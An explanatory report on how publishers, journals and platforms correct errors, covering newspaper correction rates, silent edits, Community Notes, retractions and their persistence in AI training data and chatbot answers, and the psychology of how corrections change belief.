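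About 69% of the sources replied. They reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of those they checked. The papers had published corrections for 23 of these stories (1.9%), and no paper had corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

This is partly because the papers rarely heard about their errors. Maier writes in Nieman Reports that only about one source in ten told the newspaper about the error. Many of the rest thought it was too small to matter. Others thought a correction would do little good, or feared the paper would retaliate.

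But complaints rarely led to corrections. Sources said they had told the paper about errors in 130 stories, and the papers corrected four of those, or 3%. The other 19 corrections were for stories whose surveyed source hadn't complained, so somebody else must have noticed the errors. Survey research that Maier cites found that most American editors and reporters believed a correction "always" follows a detected error.

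*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) compares European papers with a larger American sample from the same research programme. Its main weakness is that sources decided what counted as an error. The most common factual error in the American stories was misquotation, which sources reported in 21% of them, but some of those sources may have misremembered or regretted what they said. Earlier research also found that reporters often disagree with their sources about whether something is an error.

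Many of the errors were also trivial, such as a wrong age or job title. American sources rated the factual errors 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). If only one in ten of Maier's 1,220 flawed stories deserved a correction, and all 23 corrections went to those, the papers would still have corrected only 19% of the stories that deserved it, compared with 2% of all the flawed stories.

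The count is also from the print era. A website can fix an error in seconds, and readers can complain more easily than they could by post. But Maier and a colleague surveyed 155 American newspapers in the late 2000s and found that only half always copyedited the stories they put online. A similar count for today's news sites is hard to find, so 2% remains the best available figure for the correction rate, though the rate in 2026 could be very different.

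The number of corrections a publisher issues is a poor guide to how many errors it makes. When National Public Radio began vigorously finding and correcting mistakes, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. The New York Times went from about one correction a day in 1982 to nine a day in 2004, after making it easier for readers to report errors. Bloomberg's three dozen corrected AI summaries could likewise reflect unusual diligence or an unusual number of errors.

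Maier's response rate may be the most useful result for publishers of AI explainers. Only about a tenth of the sources who found an error had reported it unprompted, but more than two-thirds of all the sources answered when asked. That strengthens the case for sending explainers to the people they mention, or at least surveying a sample of them.

### Silent edits

Publishers often change articles without issuing a correction. For *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues collected 608,723 articles from American and British news sites over nine months that included much of 2022. Their software saved each article as soon as it appeared, fetched it again later and compared the two versions. The text had changed in 27% of the articles, and on average fewer than 5% of those had an editor's note or another explicit notice of what had changed.

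CNN explained the change in 25% of its altered articles and Fox News in 10%, but the New York Times and the Guardian did so in only 0.7%. The researchers found no explicit notices from the BBC or the Daily Mail. Many sites show that an article has been "updated", sometimes automatically, but readers can't tell from this whether the publisher fixed a comma or a false accusation.

Most of these changes probably weren't corrections. News sites add to a story as it develops, and nobody expects a note each time. The researchers judged that at many of the outlets, 15–25% of the changed paragraphs no longer followed from the original, but that includes paragraphs with fresh news. The explicit notices also include ordinary updates, such as a note that the story now reflected a Senate vote. So these figures can't be used to work out how often errors were corrected, but they show how easily a quiet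 fix could go unnoticed among the other edits.

Some of the edits reversed the facts. An article about the war in Ukraine first said that Russian officials were forcing 60,000 people from Kherson to the western side of the Dnipro river. A later version changed only one word, "western" to "eastern", and few readers of the first version would have spotted the difference.

Headlines change too, and many people read only the headline. Guo, Kondracki and colleagues tracked roughly 411,000 articles and found about 41,000 altered headlines (*Verba Volant, Scripta Volant*).

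A silent edit helps later readers as much as a published correction does, but it doesn't help people who have already read the error, even if they return to the page. It also makes the publisher's error rate harder for outsiders to estimate. Published corrections can be uninformative too. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* (2007) describes a study of 600 corrections from 70 newspapers, of which only 30% specified when the error had appeared.

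Scientific journals also make silent edits. Researchers at Radboudumc, a Dutch university hospital, and their colleagues had found 131 cases by February 2025. *Academ-AI* (2024), a rare count involving AI, covers about 500 journal articles that seemed to contain undisclosed AI text. The journals had corrected or retracted only 15 of them (3%), and five of the 15 had received a silent edit. That rate is close to what Maier found for newspapers, but it isn't a correction rate for factual errors, because the complaint was usually that the authors had hidden their use of AI.

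### How many people a correction reaches

*Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019), from News Co/Lab, a media literacy project at Arizona State University, states that corrected stories never reach as many people as the originals. That is probably true with few exceptions, but it leaves the size of the gap unknown. The best measurements come from the social network X, which publishes data on its Community Notes.

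Community Notes are short explanations that users write about posts they consider misleading. Other users rate each note, and X shows it under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms have adopted versions of the system. Unlike newspaper corrections, these notes come from outsiders. They appear on the post itself, where readers are most likely to see them.

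Community notes usually appear too late for most readers. For posts from October 2022 to June 2024, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found a median of 18.1 hours between a post and a visible note. On average, the posts got half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median delay of 15.3 hours and a mean of 65.7, which is higher because some notes take many days. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that writing the first note took a median of 10.4 hours, and that raters needed another 7.2 to reach a verdict.

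Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this delay in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023, 6,757 of which received a visible note. They compared each noted post with a weighted average of similar posts that never got a note, to estimate what would have happened without one. After a note appeared, the post got 46.1% fewer further reposts than expected, but the reduction over the post's whole life was only 11.6%. For views, the reductions were 13.5% after the note and 5.5% over the post's whole life.

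We can also use these percentages to estimate how much of the audience saw a post before its note appeared. The average post with a note got 2.73 million views, about 160,000 fewer than it would have had without one. If those 160,000 are 13.5% of the views it would otherwise have gained after the note appeared, it had already gained about 1.71 million. So about 63% of the views came before anyone could see the note. The same calculation for reposts gives 85%.

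Chuai and colleagues (2026) estimate a larger effect in the version of their study that *Nature Communications* published in May, with 61.2% fewer reposts after a note. But a note can't undo the reposts made before it appears.

Probably few of those early viewers see the correction. X alerts people who have liked, reposted or replied to a post if it later gets a note. But the average post in Slaughter and colleagues' data had 2.73 million views and only about 18,000 likes, reposts and replies combined, so more than 99% of views would not have triggered an alert. Some of those viewers may have seen the post again or heard about the error elsewhere, but nobody knows how many.

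According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), X displayed only 10.0% of the notes that users wrote between November 2022 and July 2024, and 30.2% of the displayed notes later disappeared when their status changed. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024. Some of the notes that never appeared were surely wrong or unnecessary, so the 10.0% figure isn't the share of false posts that were corrected.

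AI now writes some of the notes. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) argue in *Community Notes Across Platforms* that this moves the main bottleneck from writing notes to rating them. People still have to judge whether each note is accurate, fits the post and is useful to readers, and raters' attention is limited.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that 14.1% of AI-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of notes written by people. X has also introduced notes that its AI model Grok drafts and then revises in response to users' suggestions, but only 1.8% of these reached helpful status. They improved with revision, but raters took longer to reach a verdict on them, and half had five raters or fewer. Most were also about posts that had no other notes, and such posts might have been harder to judge.

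A publisher that corrects its own work could be much faster than Community Notes, because it doesn't need strangers to agree first. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that replies disputing a misleading post tend to appear before the first note does. The study looked only at posts that received a note, so it leaves out errors that nobody spotted. Still, it suggests that a publisher could often learn of an error from replies to its posts before anyone issues a formal correction.

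Guo and colleagues estimate that fixing a headline is useful for about ten hours, after which most of its spread on Twitter is over. The New York Times took 17 days to correct the Poilievre quote, although a reader had pointed out the error the day after publication. An editor who checked replies twice a day might have fixed it within ten hours, or soon after, with little extra work.

AI could also help corrections reach further by finding other copies of the same error. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received notes on X and found that 140 of them also appeared on Bluesky, another social network. Nearly half of the matching Bluesky posts went up after the note existed, so a platform could have corrected them immediately. The researchers' automated system was right in 72.6% of the matches it proposed, so an editor would need to check its short list before any notes were attached.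 A publisher with thousands of AI explainers could use a similar search, since a model that gets a fact wrong on one page may well repeat the error on others.

### What a correction does to trust

Editors have reason to worry about how readers will react to a correction. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 2,862 Americans recruited online saw an imitation Twitter feed. In the feed, the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. The story was based on a real one that both the CBC and the New York Times had to retract because the man's account was unreliable.

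People then saw a second set of tweets. One group saw the CBC retract the story. Another saw a third party ask why the news organisations had relied on such a source. Two groups saw both messages, in opposite orders, and a control group saw neither. The researchers measured belief in the story and trust in the CBC before and after, on four-point scales.

Only 19% of the people who saw the retraction still thought the claim was accurate, compared with 63% of the control group. But the retraction also lowered trust in the CBC by 0.11 points. In standard deviations, the gain in accuracy was more than seven times as large as the loss of trust. Trust fell most among people who had trusted the media most, who may also be the readers whose disappointment would hurt a publisher most.

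The third party's criticism alone lowered trust by 0.06 points. When people saw both messages, trust fell by 0.17 if the CBC had spoken first and 0.14 if the critic had, a difference that could be due to chance. So admitting the error first didn't help the CBC. Once a critic had raised doubts, a retraction lowered trust by a further 0.08 points.

Other studies have had mixed results. Surveys in the Netherlands and Sweden found that people say they value news organisations that admit mistakes, and that they view a corrected error somewhat more favourably. But in a Swedish experiment from 2014, people trusted an article with a correction no more than one without. The article had misstated the cost of a water park, a much less embarrassing error than a fake executioner. The loss of trust in the American experiment may therefore apply mainly to serious errors, which readers most need to hear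 about.

Correcting other people's claims may also reduce trust in the news. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments in Chile, with 1,472 people in total, in which political fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but also made them trust the news less and see the media as more biased. This happened especially when a fact-check contradicted something that suited their politics. Perhaps reading about falsehoods makes people more suspicious of everything, including the publication that exposed them.

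All of these effects are short-term. Freitag and colleagues tested one story from a broadcaster that most Americans hardly know, and measured trust minutes later. A subscriber who sees a paper correct small errors every week for ten years might come to trust it more, but a few-minute experiment couldn't detect that.

Uncorrected errors also seem to reduce trust, at least among people who notice them. In the American data that Porlezza and colleagues used, sources who found more factual errors in a story considered the newspaper less credible (a correlation of −0.24), and more severe errors went with a larger drop. The relationship could partly run the other way, since someone who already dislikes a paper may look harder for mistakes. Most of these sources had never complained, so the newspaper wouldn't have known it was losing their confidence.

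### What an AI label does to trust

Publishers of AI explainers face a similar problem before anyone finds an error, because readers trust text less when they know AI wrote it. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had really written it. Labelling a headline as false had about three times the effect. People seemed to assume the AI label meant that AI had written everything without human supervision.

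In an experiment Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon published in 2025, about 1,500 Americans read news articles with or without an AI label. The label made people trust the news organisation less, though they didn't rate the articles themselves as less accurate or fair. As in the CBC experiment, the loss was mostly among people who already trusted the news more. It largely disappeared when the article also listed the sources the AI had used.

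These results are another reason for publishers in the EU to have a person review their AI text, since reviewed text doesn't need the label. Listing sources may be a better response to the problem, because it both reassures readers and helps them check the text.

None of these three experiments tested how readers react when they learn that AI made a specific mistake. Readers might forgive a newspaper more easily for a machine's error than for a reporter's, or they might conclude that every other AI text on the site is unreliable too. The second reaction would be fairly rational, because a model's mistake is better evidence about everything else the model wrote than a reporter's mistake is about the work of colleagues.

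### Why a publisher might keep quiet

If open corrections reduce trust and most errors go unnoticed, a publisher that cares only about its reputation will be tempted to hide its mistakes. Suppose it loses an amount of trust *a* by admitting an error and *d* if it is caught hiding one, and the chance of being caught is *q*. Hiding the error loses less trust on average if *q* × *d* is less than *a*. If outsiders expose one hidden error in ten, admitting errors is better for the publisher's reputation only if it would lose more than ten times as much trust by being caught.

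Individual journalists face the same problem. Porlezza and colleagues compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, because a reporter who corrects every mistake may look worse than less careful colleagues who correct none. In 2009, the Washington Post's ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some dating from 2004, and wrote that reporters and editors could ignore such requests "with little consequence".

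In the CBC experiment, a critic's tweet lowered trust by only about half as much as a retraction did. On its own, this result doesn't support the usual reply that an error does far more damage to trust if it is hidden and then comes out. But the critic only asked questions, and most people went on believing the story. Relative to how far each message changed people's beliefs, the critic's tweet did nearly three times as much damage to trust. A critic with proof might therefore have done more harm than the retraction, although this is a rough extrapolation from small effects. Participants also weren't told that the CBC had known about the error and kept quiet, which would probably anger people most.

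Hiding errors also becomes riskier as they pile up. If each quiet fix has a 2% chance of being discovered, a publisher that makes 100 of them has an 87% chance that at least one will be. Publishers of AI explainers can reach 100 errors quickly. A journalist who finds one quiet fix has a reason to look for others, and a pattern makes a much bigger story than a single mistake. Software can compare two versions of every article on a site, as Tsoukaladelis and colleagues did with more than 600,000 articles, so the chance of exposure is likely to grow.

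A publisher might reasonably decide that the trust it loses through corrections is trust it hadn't earned. News Co/Lab, which worked on the CBC experiment, argued in Nieman Lab that newsrooms should be willing to accept a short-term loss of credibility. This is ethically right, but it means the most honest publishers take a loss that their competitors avoid, and Maier's figures suggest that few newspapers were willing to do so.

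Outside audits would weaken the incentive to hide errors, because they would count errors whether or not the publisher had corrected them. If an independent group regularly checked a random sample of each publisher's explainers, as Maier did with newspaper stories, readers could compare error rates directly. The group would have to save each explainer at release, or the publisher could silently fix an error before anyone counted it.

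## Scientific retractions: how long they take and how errors outlive them

Scientific journals keep much better records of their mistakes than newspapers do. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a dated notice and leaves the paper online. Later papers that use the retracted work also cite it, while newspaper readers leave no such record of what they took from an article. Researchers can therefore count scientific retractions, measure how long each took, and check whether people kept citing the paper.

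### From complaint to notice

A retraction usually starts when someone notices a problem, such as a result they can't reproduce or the same image in two papers. They write to the journal or post a comment on PubPeer, a website for discussing published research. The editors ask the authors to explain, and may ask the authors' university to investigate. If this takes a long time, the journal can publish an "expression of concern" to warn readers. Its editorial board makes the final decision on whether to retract the paper.

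The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which many journals look to for guidance, issued retraction guidelines in 2009. According to *A protocol to gather, characterize and analyze incoming citations of retracted articles* (2021), COPE recommends that a retraction notice explain why the findings are unreliable and distinguish misconduct from honest error. The journal keeps the paper but marks it "RETRACTED" on page after page, according to the legal website Slaw (2024).

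After a journal retracts a paper, databases have to record the retraction. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, flags retracted papers. The news site Retraction Watch keeps a database that held over 63,000 retractions in January 2026 (Retraction Watch, 2026). Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for papers, now distributes that database, so a publisher or software company can check any reference list against it.

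The record still has gaps, because journals also make silent edits. Researchers found 131 of them by going back to papers that critics had already flagged on PubPeer and social media, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024). One cancer journal had published 76 of the 131. Nobody can tell how common such edits are without earlier copies to compare. The researchers want publishers to log every change publicly, according to Physics World's *Study reveals the growing trend of ‘stealth corrections’* (2025).

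### How many papers, and how long it takes

*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports that journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record. Most came from Hindawi, a publisher where organised fraudsters had corrupted peer review. Estimates for later years vary. The blog post *4,500+ Research Papers Were Retracted in 2025* (2026) counts 4,544 for 2025. But Retraction Watch's database, which held over 55,000 entries in February 2025 (Retraction Watch, 2025), had grown by roughly 8,000 by the following January. Some of the new entries were probably older retractions added late.

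Yearly retraction totals depend heavily on a few large batches. The Elsevier journal Heliyon retracted 620 articles in 2025, up from 24 the year before, according to RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report*.

Retraction is still rare. Venturini and colleagues examined 107 million papers from 1992 to 2021 and found that journals had retracted about 0.12% of those published in 2021. The share doubled roughly every 5.6 years over the period, either because more papers were bad or because people got better at catching them. The retraction rate doesn't measure how many unreliable papers remain. If 2% of the papers published in 2021 deserved retraction, journals would have retracted only 6% of the papers that deserved it.

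For papers from the last decade of the data, the median delay between publication and retraction was about two years. The true figure is probably higher, because this median leaves out papers that journals haven't retracted yet. At Bioengineered, a Taylor & Francis journal, the cleanup has taken much longer. Clarivate put the journal on hold in 2024 and removed it from its Web of Science index in May 2025 over concerns about its papers. The journal retracted another 119 papers in October 2026 and was still investigating, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

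### Citations after retraction

Retraction reduces citations but doesn't end them. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) cites a 2022 estimate by Kühberger and colleagues that retraction cuts a paper's citations by about 60% compared with papers that weren't retracted.

Few citations of retracted papers mention the retraction. In biomedical papers, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) found that only 5.4% of passages citing a work after its retraction mentioned the retraction, according to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026). In the humanities, *A quantitative and qualitative open citation analysis of retracted articles* (2021) found that 2.25% of citing works did.

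In a study of biomedical papers retracted between 1966 and 1997, almost 94% of citations did not acknowledge the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider later found nearly the same rate, although by then researchers could look up a paper's status in seconds.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, took a random sample, across all fields, of 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Other authors had cited 53% of them a year or more after the retraction. Most of these papers had few such late citations, but one received 637 of the 2,210 total. Gracia could confirm how the citing paper used the retracted one in only 24 cases. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

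Some late citations do little harm because they mention the paper only in passing or for a point the retraction doesn't affect. Others come from papers that were already finished when the notice appeared, although Gracia's one-year gap should exclude many of those.

A rough calculation can show whether it matters more to retract papers quickly or to make researchers aware of retractions. Suppose a paper would have collected 100 citations, spread evenly over ten years, but the journal retracts it after two. By then, 20 papers have cited it. Retraction cuts the other 80 citations to 32, and about 30 of those don't mention the retraction. So more papers cite it without a warning after the retraction than before.

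In this example, about 50 papers cite the work without a warning. If the journal retracted it after one year instead of two, the total would fall to about 44. If half of the later authors who missed the retraction learned of it and either dropped the citation or added a warning, it would fall to about 35. Real citations aren't spread so evenly, but for a paper that is cited for many years, making the retraction better known may well do more good than retracting the paper sooner.

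More people hear about a retraction when the paper is well known, but an error in an obscure paper does less damage each year. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compared retracted papers with similar unretracted ones. Highly cited papers lost a larger share of their later citations when retracted, and their retractions got more attention online.

### Why people keep citing retracted papers

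Errors persist after a retraction partly because people work from saved copies. A PDF downloaded before the retraction doesn't change when the journal marks the online version, and a researcher may cite it years later without checking the journal's website. Copies in online archives have the same problem, and a Wikipedia article may still describe the findings as sound.

Authors also copy references from one another. In 2003 Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury traced identical misprints through reference lists and estimated that only about a fifth of the people who cite a paper have read it. Someone who copies a reference won't see a retraction notice on the journal's page. Even careful authors can rely on a retracted paper indirectly, for example by citing a review that used its data. They may never see the retracted paper's title, and the review usually carries no warning.

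Missing database flags are another cause, though this varies. OpenAlex, a free index of research, had flagged 392 of the 397 papers in Gracia's sample as retracted, but that information hadn't reached many of the people citing them.

In 2024 the National Information Standards Organization, an American standards body, recommended that publishers put "RETRACTED:" at the start of a retracted paper's title and notify databases of the retraction. A label in the title stays with the reference when somebody copies it. Hsiao and Schneider's figure of 5.4% predates this recommendation, so citing authors may now acknowledge retractions more often.

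### AI text in journals

Journals seldom act on AI text that gets past their editors. Alex Glynn's Academ-AI collection had 768 suspected cases of undeclared AI use at the latest count. Most contain phrases that an author apparently pasted from a chatbot, such as "as of my last knowledge update". Few of the first 500 or so cases received a formal notice, and those notices came a median of 104 days after publication. Five articles were corrected but not retracted, and only one of them then met the journal's rules on declaring AI use.

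A leftover chatbot phrase can lead people to worse problems in an article, though it doesn't make the article false by itself. One article's reference list contained "regenerate response", the label of a chatbot button. This prompted a check of the whole list, and 18 of the 76 references appeared not to exist. The reviewers and copy editors had missed all 18, which fits the low catch rates in tests of peer review.

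It is easy to confirm that a reference is invented, but retracting the paper can still take months. 李 and 梅 (2026) describe three recent cases in *谁的锅？因为虚假引用，他们的文章被知名期刊撤了*. The American journal PNAS published a commentary on the ageing brain in September 2025 and retracted it in July 2026. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identification numbers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references couldn't be found in public databases. The authors had also used AI to make a figure, which was against the journal's rules.

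The Journal of Medical Ethics took about eight months to retract a paper with invented references, and also found signs that someone had manipulated its peer review. A paper on fertility in Hong Kong was retracted after only two months, at the request of one of its authors. Searching for a dozen references takes perhaps half an hour, so most of the delay in such cases must come from waiting for somebody to look and then from the journal's procedures.

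Elsevier's AI-written questions and answers got even less formal treatment. The AI had apparently confused Williams-Hoffman's study with earlier research cited in it, and so gave the number of measurements as three instead of 51. Williams-Hoffman told Times Higher Education that if a paper in the field "only analysed three samples, I would toss it".

The paper appeared in September 2024, and Williams-Hoffman found the error the following March. Nobody had told the author about the AI text, so it isn't known how long it had been there. Elsevier said it removed the text because a short test had ended. A colleague who studies bushfires had found similar mistakes in an AI summary of another paper and reported them to the journal, but never got a reply.

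If Williams-Hoffman had written "three" in the paper by mistake, the journal would normally have published a dated erratum and linked to it from the paper. The AI text was outside that system, so a researcher who dismissed the study after reading it would have found no correction notice.

### Retracted papers inside AI systems

AI companies train language models on large collections of text that include old copies of papers. Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific text for training models, and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them. For 79% of those, the collection contained no mention of the retraction.

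Models that can't search the web seldom identify retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three such models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. When asked whether each paper had been retracted, the models wrongly answered no for 82% to 88% of them. When they answered yes, the reasons they gave were usually wrong. They almost never labeled a sound paper as retracted.

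Chatbots are even less likely to mention retractions unprompted. Thelwall and colleagues had earlier asked ChatGPT to assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had serious problems. It wrote 30 reports on each, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or concern, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. It rated most of the papers highly.

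Some chatbots did better at warning about retractions. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots which study had reached a certain conclusion. The right answer was always a retracted paper on stem cells, so naming it was fine as long as the chatbot added a warning. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted papers and gave a warning in about 46 of those, or 62%. Grok 3 gave a warning in 32 of 69 such answers, or 46%. DeepSeek's chatbot used only one retracted paper, but mostly because it invented references in 82 of its answers.

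*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test, which took nine free AI tools through the steps of a literature search in mid-2025. The test used 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited retracted papers. The tools had to give an overview of the topic, list important articles, summarise the paper, say whether it had been retracted, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting everything right for eight papers.

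None of the three tools sold specifically for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, got everything right for any paper. When asked only about the topic, SciSpace presented eight of the 15 papers without a warning, while Microsoft Copilot presented two. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that research tools search fixed databases that their makers don't update often enough, which would make those databases another kind of saved copy.

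The products in these tests have since changed, and paid versions may have been better even then, but the problem hasn't gone away. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). ChatGPT called one study "the most directly relevant" without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. This single example can't show how often such answers occur.

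Adding retraction data to research tools helps a lot. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review tested several tools with questions about 21 retracted papers, and Consensus cited 18 of them without a warning. After the company added data from Retraction Watch and other sources, the number fell to five in a later test, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database.

Gracia's experiment with EU law suggests why. The EU sometimes publishes a law with an error and later issues a correction. For example, the French version of a directive on working hours in road transport first required certain records to be kept for at least one year instead of two. Gracia found that 95.5% of such errors were still uncorrected in a dataset for training legal AI.

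Gracia then asked five models 59 questions each about serious corrected errors. More than half of the answers matched neither version of the law. Of the 127 that matched one, 45% gave the old, wrong version. Only one of the 295 answers was a form of "I don't know." When Gracia showed the models both versions side by side, they picked the right one 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. When Gracia added dates and labels showing which version was the correction, the four larger models picked the right one at least 99% of the time.

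An AI model did nearly all the checking for this study, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools. The study also doesn't show that the wrong answers came from the datasets it examined. Still, the models could use a correction when they had one, and the labels made such a large difference that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain it.

A retraction label has to be somewhere the AI system will use it. Three papers in Thelwall's larger set of supposedly sound papers turned out to be retracted, with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the models recognised the retraction in eight out of nine answers. But *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* reports that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no warning when asked to summarise an uploaded PDF with a large "RETRACTED" stamp across its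 pages. Thelwall had asked the models about retraction, which a reader who wants a summary normally doesn't do.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems as one minus the share of supporting citations that point to a retracted paper without noting the retraction. A report with 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.95. Retracted papers are rare, so almost any system would score close to 1 on ordinary questions. The test is therefore useful mainly on disputed topics or in fields with a lot of fraud.

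### How correcting an explainer differs

Retractions often involve misconduct. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched, 27% of the notices cited errors or unreliable results, but many others cited fake peer review, manipulated images or plagiarism. A retraction can damage the authors' careers, so they have reason to fight it, and the journal has to be sure of its case. An AI system has no career to protect, and its publisher can check the disputed sentence against the source and fix it the same day, without withdrawing the rest of the piece.

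The two-year median is therefore much too high an estimate for correcting explainers. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematics manuscripts within a day, even though those needed expert judgement. But Elsevier took weeks to change one number, so even a simple correction needs someone whose job is to handle complaints.

Once copies exist, corrections to explainers are harder to track than retractions of papers. A retracted paper has a permanent identifier, and any AI company can look it up in a free database before using it. Most news summaries and reference pages have no such identifier, and no shared database lists their corrections. A company trying to remove corrected explainers from its training data, or at least label them, would have to check each publisher's site for a correction note, which might not be there.

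## What people believe after they see a correction

A person who has read and accepted a correction may still reason from the error. Psychologists have studied this "continued influence effect" since the 1980s, mostly with made-up news stories, the best known of which is about a warehouse fire.

### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, had 81 University of Michigan students read a series of short messages about a fire. An early message reported that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some students later read that this was wrong and the closet had been empty. Others read the same correction, then a message about gasoline-soaked rags found in suspicious circumstances, which suggested arson. Johnson and Seifert's fuller 1994 article used the same story and became the model for many later experiments.

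The students then answered questions that required some inference, such as what could have caused the explosions, and the researchers counted the answers that fitted the paint and gas. Students who never saw a correction gave 4.32 such answers on average. Those who read only that the closet was empty gave 4.14, so the correction alone made almost no difference. When the messages also included arson as an explanation, the average fell to 2.60, close to the 2.10 among students who had read about arson but never about paint and gas.

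The students had noticed the correction. Of those who read only that the closet was empty, 95% remembered the correction when the researchers asked.

Another experiment, with 61 students, suggests that false information lasts when it explains something. Some students read that the paint and gas were in a shop across the street, where they couldn't have fed the fire. Most remembered this detail, but they gave only 1.13 answers on average that fitted it, compared with 3.40 among students who had read about the closet and then the correction. When asked directly what caused the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas. So people may still reason from a false belief after they stop stating it.

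Later research found bare corrections more effective. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated the warehouse experiment online with 78 Americans. A bare correction clearly reduced the number of answers consistent with the paint and gas. Adding the arson explanation made no clear further difference, but with only 21 to 32 people in each group, the study could easily have missed one.

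### Why the error lasts

Psychologists have two main explanations for the continued influence effect. One is that a correction leaves a gap in the reader's understanding of what happened. A person who reads about the fire forms an account of it in which the paint and gas were the cause. If a correction removes that cause without replacing it, the account no longer makes sense, so the person keeps using the original one. This would explain why the arson message helped.

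The other explanation is that people keep both the error and the correction in memory but don't always recall both. The error comes to mind easily because it is familiar, while remembering that it was wrong takes effort. In the warehouse experiment, nearly everyone could recall the bare correction when asked, but they may not have thought of it when explaining the explosions.

In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested these explanations against each other. They had 435 people read a news report about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish. One source blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence against the company. Each source was either a journalist, whom people tend to believe, or a blogger, whom they believe less. Half of the participants learned who was speaking just before each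 statement, and half only afterwards.

Among people who knew the source first, a journalist's accusation had more lasting influence than a blogger's, and a journalist's correction did more to remove that influence. The source of the accusation or correction made no difference among people who learned it later, even though they knew it well before the final questions. If the error lasted only because of what people recalled at the end, this late knowledge should have mattered.

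The researchers also asked people during the story how they understood events. The more the accusation remained in someone's account after the correction, the more it influenced their final answers. This only partly supports the first explanation, because the credibility of the person making the correction also had an effect that didn't depend on people's accounts. Both explanations are probably partly right.

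The result suggests that publishers should name a credible source at the start of a correction. Readers who learn only at the end that the information came from the union or the study's author may already have decided how much to change their minds.

### How much a correction removes

Researchers can measure how much a correction helped by comparing people who saw an error and its correction with people who saw only the error. They can also compare the corrected group with people who never saw the error, to measure how much of its influence remains.

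Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim from 0 to 100. Those who never saw the claim average 20, those who saw it average 80, and those who also saw a correction average 40. The correction lowered belief by 40 points, but belief is still 20 points higher than among people who never saw the claim. It would be accurate to report either that corrections work or that errors persist.

*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues, combined the results of experiments covering 52 samples and 6,878 people. It reported effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. Seeing misinformation had an effect of 2.41 to 3.08. Corrections reduced belief by 1.14 to 1.33, and the misinformation's remaining influence was 0.75 to 1.06. A correction therefore removed between a third and three-quarters of the original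 effect, depending on which figures one compares.

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people. It found that misinformation still had a slight influence after correction, with a correlation of *r* = –.05, barely distinguishable from zero. The minus sign means that corrected people were still slightly worse off.

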